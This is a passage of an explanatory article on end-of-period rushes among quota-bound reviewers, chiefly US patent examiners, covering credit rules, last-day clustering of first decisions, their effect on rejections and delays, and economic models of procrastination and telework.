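# Deadline bunching and end-of-period rushes among reviewers with quotas

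## What a periodic quota is and what counts as a rush

A periodic quota is a required number of completed decisions per fixed period, after which the count returns to zero. Patent examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), for example, must finish a set amount of work every two weeks. An examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications for anything that already discloses the invention, and writes a decision that allows or rejects it. The office gives credit for certain decisions and compares the total with a target at the end of each period. Police officers, judges and drug regulators work under a periodic quota or something close to one. Economists and legal scholars study these jobs to find out when decisions pile up before the deadline, why they do, and whether the hurried ones are worse.

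Every patent application is worth two credits, or "counts". The office allows about 19 to 35 hours per application, depending on the technology, according to the USPTO's public slides *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). In fiscal year 2025, examiners spent about 77% of each 80-hour fortnight, or about 62 hours, examining. An examiner at the standard grade whose field allows 25 hours per application therefore has a target of about five counts each fortnight, equal to the decisions on roughly two and a half applications. The most senior examiners must produce 45% more in the same hours.

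### The parts of a periodic quota

A periodic quota needs an output that someone can count, a period, a reset to zero, and a consequence for falling short.

A quota rarely counts all of a reviewer's work. The USPTO's manual for examiners gives credit for a first action on the merits, which is the first rejection or allowance that an examiner writes on an application. *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) explains that an examiner earns no credit for the hours she spends on a second non-final rejection to correct a first one that left out some of the grounds.

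The deadline matters because the count then resets, so a decision that an examiner finishes a day late counts only toward the next fortnight's target. In practice, resets are often less strict. Supervisors look at examiners' totals every quarter as well as every fortnight, so an examiner can make up a missed fortnight before the quarter ends. Crouch (2025), writing on the patent law blog Patently-O, charted the office's output and found a peak every two weeks, a higher one every three months, and a messy one at the end of the fiscal year.

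Frakes and Wasserman report that an examiner typically has to beat her target to be promoted and can eventually lose her job if she misses it. For fiscal year 2026, the office raised the requirement for a "fully successful" rating from 95% of the target to 100% and rated anything below 90% unacceptable.

Unlike a periodic quota, a per-case clock sets a deadline that runs from the arrival of each case, so due dates are spread across the calendar as arrivals are. In *Examination Time and the Production System*, Faile (2016), then the patent office's deputy commissioner for operations, distinguished production, the number of actions an examiner completes per period, from workflow, the completion of each action within its expected time. In practice the two overlap because offices tend to check per-case clocks on fixed dates. Frakes and Wasserman found that the workflow goals overwhelmingly lined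 up with the end of the fortnight, and they treat both targets as one deadline.

An informal deadline is a date, such as a month-end or holiday, by which people try to finish pending work although no rule requires it. Patent applications have no general due date at the end of the month, yet Balasubramanian, Lee and Sivadasan (2018) found in *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality* that filings cluster then. Attorneys they interviewed pointed to monthly deadlines inside many law firms, though it is unclear how binding these are. Drug regulators also have informal deadlines.

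A periodic quota gives employers less control over timing but gives reviewers more flexibility. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) contrasts it with a continuous incentive, a reward that shrinks with each day an item waits. Under a quota, a reviewer can group similar cases or leave a puzzling one overnight, but she can also leave nearly everything to the last evening before the deadline.

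### Dates, effort and quality

The word "rush" can refer to clustered submission dates, clustered effort or a fall in quality, which are separate things. Official records usually contain only the dates. End-loading means that a disproportionate share of a period's decisions is dated on its last day or the days just before. An end-of-period rush is end-loading in which each decision also gets less time than it would have had earlier in the period. Whether the decisions are then worse is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

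The date on a file can be a poor guide to when the work was done. Crouch examined more than a million office actions from 2022 to 2024 and found that more arrived on the deadline, the second Saturday of the fortnight, than on any other day. Several examiners told him that they had usually done significant work beforehand and only finalised it on the Saturday, so the peak may overstate how many people were cramming. Junior examiners also need a supervisor's approval, and approvals often come in on Saturdays, so the date may reflect when the supervisor approved the work more than when the examiner did it. These few conversations establish that this happens, but not how common it is.

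Holding back means keeping finished work and submitting it at the deadline. If reviewers do only this, their effort stays even and only the submission dates cluster. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?*, the published version of their 2016 paper, therefore acknowledge that end-loading alone does not show whether examiners procrastinate.

Clustered effort does not prove a fall in quality either. A reviewer may work a longer last day and give every case its usual time. Or she may cut only time that did not affect the decision, such as a final ten minutes spent polishing the prose on each case. Where haste does cause errors, they should lean towards whichever decision is quickest to reach. That is a rejection in some jobs and an approval in others, so a study that looks only for wrongful approvals can miss these errors.

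### The benchmark for clustering

Calling a share of last-day decisions "disproportionate" requires some idea of what share to expect. Frakes and Wasserman give the example of a journalist who takes 14 days to write a story. Nobody can tell from the delivery date alone whether she worked throughout or did nothing for 13 days. A quota helps because the employer has already decided how much work fits into the period.

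If decisions are spread evenly over a fortnight with ten working days, 10% fall on the last day, and any share above that is excess. More generally, if a period has *n* working days and a share *s* of decisions falls on the last one, the excess is *s* − 1/*n*. Frakes and Wasserman apply this measure to the third round of patent review, which usually comes after a rejected applicant has paid for another review. In that round, 11% of decisions fell on the last day, an excess of one percentage point.

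The benchmark assumes that people mind giving up leisure more with each additional hour they work in a day, so someone who sticks to her plans has a reason to spread the work out. This assumption is plausible for desk work, and Frakes and Wasserman use it in their model.

The 10% figure depends on how many days reviewers work. A public holiday leaves nine working days and raises the even share to 11%, while working through weekends lowers it, to about 7% if reviewers use all 14 days equally. Large cases can also raise the last-day share without any rush. Suppose a reviewer owes four decisions a fortnight, starts afresh after each reset, and spends two and a half days on each. She finishes in the middle of day 3, at the end of day 5, in the middle of day 8 and at the end of day 10. A quarter of her decisions are dated the last day, although she works at a steady pace. The effect shrinks when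 cases are small and numerous, or when unfinished work carries over from one period to the next. Even in this rather contrived example, the last-day share is only about half the one that Frakes and Wasserman report for patent examiners' first decisions.

### What uneven time costs

A rush can lower quality even when total hours stay the same. Suppose a reviewer makes 300 decisions in five 8-hour days, or 2,400 minutes. If she spreads them evenly, each gets 8 minutes. If she instead makes half of them from Monday to Thursday and leaves the other 150 to Friday, the earlier decisions get 12.8 minutes each and the Friday ones get 3.2.

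Suppose the chance of missing a fault, in an item that has one, is e^(−t/6), where t is the time spent on the item in minutes. At 8 minutes per item she misses about 26% of faults. At 3.2 minutes she misses 59%, and at 12.8 minutes 12%, which averages about 35% over the week. That is about a third more missed faults than at 8 minutes per item, for the same 40 hours of work.

Diminishing returns to time produce this result. On this curve, the first minute on an item raises the chance of a catch by 15 percentage points, and the thirteenth raises it by only 2. Moving a little time from the early items to the Friday ones would gain nearly five times as much as it lost.

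The conclusion depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If every minute were worth the same, the uneven week would do no harm. If nobody could find a fault in under ten minutes, the uneven week would do better, because the even week's 8 minutes per case would catch nothing. Cases that take a long time just to understand may have a threshold like this. For large numbers of quick checks, diminishing returns seem the safer guess.

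The same example can illustrate holding back. Suppose the reviewer spends 8 minutes on every item and finishes 60 a day, but submits only 37 or 38 a day from Monday to Thursday. By Thursday evening she has 90 finished items that she hasn't submitted, and on Friday she submits them along with that day's 60.

| The reviewer's week | Decisions dated Friday | Minutes per decision, Friday's work | Minutes per decision, earlier work | Faults missed |
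|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even work, submitted as finished | 60 | 8 | 8 | 26% |
| Half the work left to Friday | 150 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 35% |
| Even work, 90 items held back | 150 | 8 | 8 | 26% |

Someone who saw only the dates could not distinguish the week with a real rush from the week with a full drawer.

### When hard cases drift to the last day

If the cases decided on the last day differ from the others, comparing the two sets of decisions can't show whether quality fell. Researchers call this the selection problem.

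Suppose a reviewer decides 100 cases over ten days, 80 of them easy and 20 hard. She gives every case the time it needs, but still gets 5% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones wrong. If the cases come up in random order, her error rate is about 9% on any day. If she instead puts off hard cases so that the last day has ten cases, all hard, the other 90 cases fall on the first nine days. Her error rate is then 25% on the last day and about 7% before it. The last-day rate is more than three times as high, even though she hurried none of her decisions and made the same nine errors in total.

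People do sort their work in this way. Balasubramanian, Lee and Sivadasan found that patent applications filed at month-end are more complex than those filed on other days and that work quality is lower then, so a raw comparison with other days would mix the effects of complexity and rushing. In medicine, Ibanez and colleagues examined 2.4 million radiological diagnoses in *Discretionary Task Ordering* and found that doctors first take the cases they expect to finish faster. Frakes and Wasserman's 2024 paper acknowledges that patent examiners may hold close calls until the end of the fortnight. Their 2016 paper considers the opposite order, in which examiners begin with complex applications and finish with simple ones. The last day's work would then look better than it should, which could hide a real rush.

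Researchers have several remedies, and none of them is complete.

**The same reviewer compared with herself.** Careless people may also be the ones who leave work late. Suppose one reviewer errs in 10% of her cases on every day of the period and leaves 60 out of 100 to the last day, while another errs in 5% and leaves only 10. Pooled together, their last-day decisions show an error rate of 9.3% against 6.5% for the rest, although neither woman does worse on the last day. The usual regression removes this by giving each reviewer her own baseline:

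Y = γᵢ + λₜ + βL + controls

Here Y is the outcome of a decision, γᵢ is the baseline for reviewer *i*, λₜ is the baseline for year *t*, and L equals 1 if the decision came on the last day and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β measures how outcomes differ between the last day and other days within one reviewer's work. It does not correct for a reviewer's habit of postponing hard cases.

If cases are assigned at random, reviewers who habitually leave work to the end of the period receive cases no harder, on average, than those of steady workers. The day a reviewer handles a case is not random, however, so researchers use the reviewer's habit to stand in for it. Frakes and Wasserman predicted whether an application would fall on the last day from the examiner's last-day share for the year, leaving out the application in question. The difficulty of a single application should be unrelated to that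 share. But the estimate could also include the effects of anything else that changed for examiners in the years when they left more work to the end, such as a heavier workload or trouble at home. Assignment is also not purely random, since examiners specialise somewhat within their units, though the 2024 paper cites evidence that this has no bearing on whether an application deserves a patent.

**Later outcomes.** An outside verdict can show whether a decision was right, regardless of the day it was made. For patents, Frakes and Wasserman use decisions from the European Patent Office, which applies similar standards and spends considerably more on each application. They flag a possible wrongful approval when the American office grants a patent and the European office refuses the same invention, and a possible wrongful rejection in the reverse case. Only about a third of the American applications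 in their sample have a European counterpart, and European examiners can also be wrong. A later outcome also reflects the entire process rather than one day's decision. If an examiner writes a careless first rejection and corrects it a year later, the final result looks fine, and the harm shows up only in the applicant's longer wait.

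## Clustering at the deadline: patent examiners and weak first rejections

Between 2001 and 2012, examiners at the US patent office completed nearly half of their first decisions on the last day of a quota period, and on that day they allowed far fewer applications than on other days. The harm from the extra rejections depends on what happens to an application after its first rejection.

### The rounds of an examination

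A patent application describes an invention and makes claims, which define the rights the applicant requests. The office sends it to an art unit, a group of examiners in the same field of technology, and the unit's supervisor assigns it to one of them roughly at random. After her search, the examiner judges whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a specialist, and writes the first decision.

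A first rejection is "non-final", so the applicant can respond by arguing that the examiner is wrong or by narrowing the claims to avoid the objection. The examiner can then allow the patent, issue a final rejection, or issue another non-final rejection if the first one left out a reason for refusing. After a final rejection, the applicant can give up, appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, or file a request for continued examination, which opens another round on the same application.

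In Frakes and Wasserman's 2016 data, examiners allowed only 11% of applications at the first decision but 71% in the end, so roughly two-thirds of the applicants who were first rejected eventually got a patent. Nearly a quarter of applications went through at least one request for continued examination, and the average application took 1,129 days, a little over three years, from filing to final outcome.

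### Which decisions earn a count

An application is worth two counts. An examiner earns the first when she issues the first decision, whether it is a rejection or an allowance. She earns the second when the application ends, and for this purpose a request for continued examination also ends it. The table follows the rules as Frakes and Wasserman describe them in their 2016 and 2024 papers.

| Step in the examination | Credit |
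|---|---|
| First decision, whether it allows or rejects | One count |
| Second non-final rejection | None |
| Final rejection | None before 2010, part of a count since |
| Interview that the examiner arranges with the applicant or attorney | None before 2010, part of a count since |
| Allowance, abandonment by the applicant, or request for continued examination | The rest of the two counts |

These rules make a new first decision the most dependable source of credit for an examiner who is short of her quota on the last day. She cannot make an applicant give up or ask for another round of examination. She can allow an older application, but only if she is prepared to grant the patent. The backlog keeps her queue full, so she always has another first decision to make.

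Examiners who beat their annual target by 10% earn a bonus, so a single count can affect an examiner's pay. Using the inspector general's figures, Nakajima, Sasaki and Tamura report in *Examining Patent Examiners* (2020) that in the early 2000s about 90% of tenured examiners finished the year between 110% and 119% of target. Fewer than 10% reached 120%, where a further reward began. So many finished between the two thresholds probably because they watched their totals closely and eased off once they had secured the bonus.

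Errors can also affect pay and promotion, since supervisors or specialist reviewers check a random sample of decisions. But Nakajima and colleagues write that in practice the office has put quantity ahead of quality.

### The inspector general's warnings

Concern about the deadline grew out of allegations that some examiners were claiming pay for time they hadn't worked. The patent office sent the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General a memorandum on the subject in July 2013, and the Inspector General's office later learned of an earlier, 32-page version that the patent office had not officially handed over. The longer version also covered end-loading and mortgaging, in which an examiner knowingly submits incomplete work to get the credit immediately and completes it in a later fortnight. At a congressional hearing in 2014, the Commissioner for Patents conceded that a rush of decisions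 just before the deadline could be procrastination in some cases and misconduct in others.

In April 2015, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded in *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Patent Quality Assurance Practices* that the patent office's appraisals could not distinguish examiners who made good decisions from those who made poor ones, and that most examiners received above-average ratings. If that is right, examiners risked little by writing careless first rejections. A summary from August 2015 describes an anonymous letter alleging that one examiner came into the office only at the end of each quarter, to hand in work the letter called "garbage". Because the complaint was about one person, it does not show how common the habit was.

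The inspector general's 2014 and 2015 reports drew attention to end-loading, but according to Frakes and Wasserman, the reports stated only that certain percentages of examiners submitted certain percentages of their work at the end of the quarter. The inspector general blamed procrastination and suspected that quality suffered, but offered no analysis to support either view. Frakes and Wasserman also note that the figures covered only quarterly deadlines, so they missed the two-week cycle on which examiners work.

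### Twenty-six spikes a year

To measure the clustering, Frakes and Wasserman collected records on nearly 2 million applications filed between March 2001 and July 2012. The patent office's database gives the date of each decision and whether the examiner allowed or rejected the application. Their main sample contains about 1.74 million first decisions.

They began by plotting the first decisions of 2010 day by day. The chart has 26 evenly spaced spikes, one at the end of each fortnight. Examiners complete the fewest first decisions at the start of a period. The number then climbs gradually and jumps on the last day. That day is usually a Monday in these data, whereas Crouch found the peak on a Saturday in 2022 to 2024. The spikes also grow taller as a quarter nears its end, when they are tallest, as one would expect if examiners who had missed a fortnightly target put off catching up as well.

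Over the whole sample, examiners completed 48.3% of first decisions on the last day of a quota period, compared with the 10% expected if they had spread decisions evenly over the ten working days. That is roughly eight times the average for the other nine days.

Most examiners contributed to the spikes. In an appendix, Frakes and Wasserman rank 9,639 examiners by the share of first decisions each completed on the last day. Even at the 20th percentile, that share was nearly 35%.

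Supervisors' approvals account for some of the clustering, but probably not much of it. The last-day share was 53.2% for examiners who needed a supervisor's signature and 43.6% for those who could sign their own first decisions. The second group was also more senior, so the difference may reflect experience as well as slow approvals.

The spikes come from thousands of examiners, each of whom completes only a few first decisions per fortnight. An examiner who owes five counts a fortnight in a field that allows 25 hours per application has 12.5 hours per count. If half of her counts come from first decisions, she writes two or three of them each fortnight and completes about 1.2 on the last day. That is 15 hours of work on a day when she has about six hours for examining. She may have done much of the work earlier, worked until midnight or examined the applications less thoroughly. The dates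 don't distinguish between these explanations, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at what examiners decided.

### Hasty grants or hasty rejections

Examiners in a hurry could lean towards granting patents or towards rejecting them, and Frakes and Wasserman set out a case for each.

Time pressure may lead examiners to grant patents hastily because the law presumes in the applicant's favour. An examiner has to justify a rejection in writing but can allow a patent without giving reasons. If she has not had time to finish her search, the easiest course may be to stop looking and approve. The office tells examiners to allow an application when they can't find grounds to reject it within the allotted hours. The credit rules also favour allowance, since an allowance at the first decision earns both counts and a rejection earns only one.

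The argument that examiners issue hasty rejections rests on the shotgun rejection, patent practitioners' term for a quickly written, weakly reasoned first rejection that the applicant can easily overcome. For example, an examiner might reject an invention as already known and cite a scientific article that does not describe it. The applicant replies that the article is about something else, and the application returns to the examiner. By then she has earned the first count and has another chance to do the search she skipped.

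Rejection is the quick decision for a patent examiner because it lets her put off the difficult part of the examination. A grant might take fewer minutes to write, but she would have to be confident in it that same day, because an allowance ends the examination and she gets no second chance. A wrongful grant may also damage her performance review if someone checks the file.

To see which prediction held, Frakes and Wasserman tested whether each examiner allowed a smaller share of applications on the last day of a period than on her other days. They adjusted for the year, her pay grade and experience, the field of technology, the size of the applicant and whether the applicant had already filed in Europe or Japan.

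The first-round allowance rate was about 10 percentage points lower on the last day, a very large difference given that examiners allowed only 11% of applications at the first decision overall. Without the adjustments, the rates work out to about 6% on the last day and 17% on other days.

In their 2024 paper, Frakes and Wasserman repeated the comparison year by year for the most senior examiners, who sign all their own decisions, so a supervisor's delay could not affect the date. Until the office changed examiners' incentives in 2011, the first-round allowance rate on the last day was 60–100% lower, relative to the mean.

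A gap "relative to the mean" is the gap divided by the average rate for all days, so a figure of 100% doesn't mean that examiners allowed nothing on the last day. From 2008 to 2010, senior examiners allowed 5% of applications at first decisions made on the last day and 23% at those made on other days. This gap of 18 points is larger than the average rate for all days, 16%. The last-day rate was about 79% lower than the rate on other days. Examiners rejected 95% of applications on the last day and 77% on other days, a difference of about a quarter.

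The last-day drop in allowance rates was also larger for examiners who left more work to the end, as expected if shortage of time is the cause, since an examiner with little left to do has no need to rush. Frakes and Wasserman (2016) estimated that an examiner who left 20% of her first decisions to the last day had an allowance rate about 4 percentage points lower on that day than on other days. For an examiner who left 80%, it was about 17 points lower.

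Some of the gap may still arise because examiners hold doubtful applications until the end. Applicant size and earlier filing abroad, the two fixed characteristics the authors could check, barely differed between last-day applications and the rest, but neither measures how difficult an application is. When the authors instead estimated the gap from the examiner's last-day habits over the year, it shrank from about 10 points to 7.6, a result they call very similar. The drop leaves room for held-back applications to have contributed, though most of the gap remains.

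If the rush caused all of the original 10-point gap, examiners rejected about 87,000 applications at the first decision over the whole period that they would have allowed on another day. The number of careless rejections could be higher, because a hurried examiner may also reject a flawed application but cite the wrong flaw, which would not affect the allowance rate.

### After the first rejection

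If many last-day rejections are weak, examiners should have to correct more of them later. One sign of this is a second non-final rejection, in which an examiner in effect admits that her first review was incomplete. The office treats it as a mark of poor work and gives no credit for it, so she has little reason to issue one unless she has to. Frakes and Wasserman found that second non-final rejections were 1.4 to 2 percentage points more common after a last-day rejection, a modest increase of roughly 8 to 12%.

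More than four-fifths of the gap at the first decision had disappeared by the end of the examination. Applications that received their first decision on the last day were only 1.8 points less likely to end in a patent, compared with a gap of about 10 points at the first decision. Senior examiners' decisions followed the same pattern before 2011, with a final gap of 1.2 to 3.2 points.

This also counts against the idea that examiners simply save hopeless applications for the deadline. Hopeless applications would have stayed rejected.

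Frakes and Wasserman attribute the remaining 1.8 points largely to delay. The longer an examination lasts, the more likely an applicant is to abandon it, and the data count abandoned applications as not allowed. On that account, a small number of applicants run out of money or patience and lose patents they would otherwise have received. Across all the last-day decisions in the sample, 1.8 points is about 15,000 applications.

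Patents granted after a last-day first decision were nearly as sound as others. Frakes and Wasserman took American patents whose owners had also applied for protection in both Europe and Japan, and checked whether both foreign offices had approved the same invention. Both had done so for about 45% of these patents, and the share was 0.6 of a percentage point lower when the American examiner had made the first decision on the last day. In their 2024 paper, they used the European office alone as the benchmark and found that senior examiners made neither wrongful grants nor wrongful rejections more often after a last-day first decision.

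These checks are reassuring about the accuracy of final decisions. They are less reassuring about applicants who gave up, because those who also pay to file in Europe are probably better funded than most and less likely to drop out during a long examination.

### The cost in time

The main harm is delay. Applications with a last-day first decision were 2.4 percentage points more likely to go through a request for continued examination, an increase of about 10%. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that examining these applications took about 50 days longer on average, or a little over 4% of the usual three years. The estimate based on an examiner's habits over the year is smaller, at about 35 days. Delay leaves the applicant's rights uncertain, which can make the invention harder to license, and it may lead some firms to keep their inventions secret instead of patenting them.

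The best-known number from this research concerns the backlog of applications waiting at the office. In the 2016 paper, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that procrastination on first decisions may have caused as much as 17% of its annual growth, or about a sixth. They explain the calculation in a footnote:

1. The office reviews about 500,000 applications a year, and examiners make roughly half of the first decisions on the last day of a period.
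2. At about 50 extra days each, these applications add more than 12 million days of processing a year.
3. The average application takes 1,128 days, so 12 million days is equivalent to about 11,000 applications.
4. The backlog was growing by nearly 66,000 applications a year, and 11,000 is about a sixth of that.

The first two steps assume that the deadline rush causes the whole delay and that all end-loading comes from procrastination. Using 35 days instead of 50 lowers the result to about 7,700 applications, or 12% of the growth.

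A more serious problem is that the third step treats a day of waiting as a day of lost work. The office allows about 19 to 35 hours of examination for an application that stays open for three years, so the examiner is working on something else for almost all of that time. If 250,000 applications a year each stay open 50 days longer, about 34,000 more will be open at any one time. This one-time increase would not make the backlog grow faster year after year unless the share of last-day decisions also kept rising.

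End-loading can add to the backlog every year only by using up examiners' hours. The 2.4-point increase in requests for continued examination implies that about 6,000 more applications a year go into a further round, and each round should take less work than a new application because the examiner already knows the invention. Examiners also issue some extra second non-final rejections. The time they saved by writing hasty rejections must be subtracted from this extra work. The net loss of hours could be well below what 11,000 full examinations would need, so a sixth is better read as an upper limit than as a central estimate. Frakes and Wasserman's phrase "as much as" is consistent with that reading.

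### The published version

The 2016 paper was a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. The *Journal of Public Economics* published it in 2020 under a new title that ends in a question mark.

The 2020 abstract is also more cautious. In the 2016 abstract, Frakes and Wasserman wrote that their evidence pointed to procrastination rather than to various explanations in which examiners stick to their plans. In 2020, they claimed that procrastination explains "at least some portion" of the end-loading. The change is smaller than it looks, since they had already conceded in the working paper's conclusion that other explanations might account for part of the spikes. In both abstracts, they name longer examinations as the main consequence for quality.

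The backlog estimate appears in the working paper's abstract but not in the journal article's. It is easy to misattribute because the University of Texas law school's web page for Frakes and Wasserman's 2020 article reproduces the working paper's abstract, including the claim about a sixth of the backlog's growth. Anyone who cites the figure should credit the working paper.

The central findings are more reliable. In a later paper, Frakes and Wasserman repeat the 2020 article's findings that examiners completed nearly half of first decisions on the last day, that first-round rejections were much more common on that day, and that the applications decided then ended up with nearly the same chance of a patent as others. They describe the evidence for procrastination as suggestive but not conclusive. If examiners are instead saving close calls for the end of the fortnight, a last-day rejection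 postpones a hard decision, and the applicant faces the same delay.

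## Why work piles up: delay, sorting, holding back and pulling forward

At least five things can make decisions pile up at a deadline. The reviewer may keep putting off work she meant to do earlier. She may prefer to take her free time first and accept a long last day. She may leave close or unpleasant cases until the end, hold back decisions she has already finished, or pull forward work from the next period because she is short of her quota. All five can produce the same pattern of decision dates, but the remedies differ. Shorter periods should help a reviewer who keeps putting work off. They would do little for one who holds back finished decisions, and they could hurt one who has good reason to wait before deciding a difficult case.

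### Putting work off

Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall today, which leads people to put off work they had planned to do. Economists usually model it as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. On day *t*, a person values her prospects as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ measures how pleasant day *t* is for her. The ordinary discount factor δ makes each further day count for slightly less than the one before. The present-bias factor β applies once, to everything after today. If β = 1, she discounts the future but sticks to her plans, because her ranking of two days doesn't change as they get closer. If β = 0.6, she feels tomorrow's unpleasantness at only 60% of its strength. β doesn't change how she ranks two future days, since it shrinks both equally, but the ranking can flip when the earlier one becomes today.

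Suppose an examiner has to write one decision by Friday evening, and the discomfort of writing it rises by 2 units a day, from 10 on Monday to 18 on Friday. Her β is 0.6, and over so short a time δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. On Sunday, she discounts every day of the coming week equally, so she plans to write the decision on Monday, when it is least unpleasant.

| Day | Discomfort of doing it today | Discomfort of doing it tomorrow, as it feels today | What she does |
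|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | Puts it off |
| Tuesday | 12 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | Puts it off |
| Wednesday | 14 | 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 | Puts it off |
| Thursday | 16 | 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 | Puts it off |
| Friday | 18 | No time left | Writes the decision |

Every evening she sincerely intends to start the next morning, but she keeps putting it off and ends up with 18 units of discomfort instead of 10. She would start on Monday only if a day's delay raised the discomfort by more than two-thirds, and for most desk work it doesn't rise that much.

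Economists call this examiner naive, because she never foresees that she will put the work off again. A sophisticated examiner with the same β knows that if she skips Monday she will skip every day until Friday. She therefore compares 10 units now with 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 units on Friday, and starts on Monday. If her β were 0.5, however, Friday's job would feel like 9 units on Monday, and she would knowingly leave it until Friday. In Frakes and Wasserman's model of patent examiners, work clusters near the deadline whether examiners are naive or sophisticated.

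Some workers seem to know that they tend to put work off. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self Control at Work*, offered data-entry workers in India a choice between piece rates and a contract that paid less if they missed a target and no more if they met it. Frakes and Wasserman report that many workers chose the worse contract, presumably to make themselves work.

### Taking free time first

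A worker who never breaks her plans might also leave much of her work until late. *Read This Paper Later* (Fischer, 2001) examined how far this could explain what looks like procrastination. If a job takes a fixed number of hours and has a fixed deadline, the free time before the deadline is also fixed, and an hour used early is not available later. In the paper's model, anyone who prefers her pleasures sooner uses more of this free time at the start, so her working hours rise towards the deadline, as she planned and without regret.

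A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an examiner is awake for 16 hours on each of ten working days and has to work 80 hours, which leaves 80 hours of free time. Suppose also that the value of a day's free time grows with the logarithm of its length, a common way to represent diminishing returns. With *R* free hours and *n* days remaining, a naive present-biased examiner takes R/(1 + β(n − 1)) hours off today. If β is 0.6, that is 80/(1 + 0.6 × 9) = 12.5 hours on the first day.

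| Examiner | Hours worked on day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Share of all hours on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting, 5% a year | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10% |
| Ordinary discounting, 10% a day | 3.7 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 14% |
| Present bias, β = 0.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 13.5 | 17% |

On the first day, the present-biased examiner works 3.5 hours and plans to work 8.5 hours on each of the other nine. The next day she works 4.4 hours and makes a new plan, and she keeps revising it until she has 13.5 hours of work left for the last day.

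Ordinary discounting at a normal rate makes almost no difference. At 5% a year, the examiner works less than a minute longer on the last day than on the first. To produce a marked rise, the examiner has to discount by something like 10% a day, which means valuing a reward 30 days away at about 4% of its worth. Fischer similarly finds that a fully rational worker delays seriously only if she has an extremely high discount rate or an extreme willingness to swap leisure between days. The model also can't explain delay that the worker herself doesn't want.

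Nakajima and colleagues had the same problem with real examiners. When they assumed that examiners differed only in their ordinary discount factors, the median examiner appeared to value a reward a year away at 55% of the same reward received immediately, which they considered implausibly low. This model also fitted the data worse than one with present bias.

The calculation also limits how much present bias can explain. Even an examiner who worked 16 hours on the last day would do only 20% of an 80-hour fortnight then, yet examiners date nearly half of their first decisions that day, so longer hours alone can't account for the spike. Part of it may occur because examiners spend the earlier days on other tasks and leave new applications for the end.

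### Sorting, holding back and pulling forward

A reviewer who sorts her cases may work at a steady pace but leave certain ones for last. She may wait on a close call because a night's sleep or a talk with a colleague could change her mind. Economists call this benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". She may also put off a case because she dislikes it, which is hard to distinguish from present bias. Nakajima and colleagues cite a proof by the economists Heidhues and Strack that one cannot infer from completion dates alone how someone weighs the present against the future.

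A reviewer may hold back finished work because she finds it simpler to submit everything in one batch, or because she wants to be able to correct her decisions until the last moment. She may also keep some in reserve in case the next period goes badly.

Pulling forward means completing some of the next period's work early to meet this period's quota. Suppose a salesperson with a quota of ten orders has eight on the last day. She offers a discount to two customers who would have bought the following week, and they sign. She meets her quota but has two fewer orders to count toward the next one. She may have worked hard all period but had slow customers.

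| Explanation | Working hours near the deadline | Decisions made on the last day | Effect of looser supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Rise, against the worker's own plan | Hurried | More work left to the last day |
| Ordinary discounting | Rise slightly, as planned | Barely hurried | None |
| Sorting | Stay level | Unusual cases, such as close calls | None |
| Holding back | Stay level | As careful as the rest | None |
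| Pulling forward | Rise if too few cases came in earlier | Cases due in the next period | None |

These are predictions about pure types, and one reviewer can easily do several of these things in the same fortnight.

Holding back alone doesn't explain the patent data well. Examiners file about half of their first decisions before the last day, so they don't save everything up. Frakes and Wasserman also point to the taller spikes at the end of each quarter. If an examiner worked steadily and submitted all her saved decisions at each fortnightly deadline, her spikes would be no taller at the end of a quarter, and her last-day rejections would be no weaker than her others. This evidence doesn't rule out partial holding back, such as an examiner who holds back two finished decisions out of five.

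Records of when examiners searched for earlier patents would be better evidence of when they worked than the dates of their decisions. De Grazia, Giczy and Pairolero (2024) study examiners' search activity in *Procrastination or Incomplete Data?*.

### Comparing the rounds of review

Frakes and Wasserman base their comparison across rounds on when the unpleasant part of an examination falls. An examiner has to understand an invention before she can judge it, and she does most of that learning in the first round. In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2008) modelled jobs with several stages and concluded that present-biased people would delay most at the stage that takes the most effort to start. Present-biased examiners would therefore be expected to leave first decisions to the end of the fortnight more often than later ones.

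Nearly 50% of first decisions fell on the last day, compared with 35% of second decisions and 11% of third decisions, which is close to an even spread. The extra clustering at the end of each quarter had also shrunk considerably by the second round.

This counts against explanations that apply equally to all paperwork, since an examiner who submits in batches for convenience would do so in every round. Slow supervisors are also an unlikely cause. Some examiners can sign their own first decisions but need a supervisor's approval for some later ones, so if approvals caused the spike, it should be at least as large in later rounds.

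The comparison does not rule out sorting, because close calls may be most common when an application is new, before the applicant has narrowed the claims and made the answer clearer. The credit rules may also explain some of the drop from 50% to 35%, even if examiners did not dislike new applications. Before 2010, examiners earned no credit for a final rejection on the day they issued it, so an examiner who was short of credit on the last day had reason to pick up a new application instead.

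### The move to working from home

Frakes and Wasserman's most informative test concerns supervision. Having a manager nearby often helps people control themselves, so someone prone to delay should delay more without one. The Patents Hoteling Program, the patent office's largest telework scheme, moved examiners away from their managers at different times. Participants gave up their desks at headquarters and worked from home at least four days a week, with the same quota as before. The program started in 2006 with 500 examiners and had more than 2,600 by 2011. To join, an examiner needed at least two years at the office, good ratings and a middle or senior grade.

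Frakes and Wasserman used freedom of information requests to get the date each examiner started working from home. They tracked each examiner's last-day share of first decisions from four years before the switch to four years after it, and compared the change with that of examiners who weren't switching at the time. Because examiners switched in different years, an office-wide policy or surge in filings should not distort the comparison.

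Before the move, the two groups followed the same trend. Immediately after it, the chance that an examiner completed a first decision on the last day rose by 7 percentage points, or nearly 14%. The mix of applications didn't change, at least in applicant size or earlier filing abroad.

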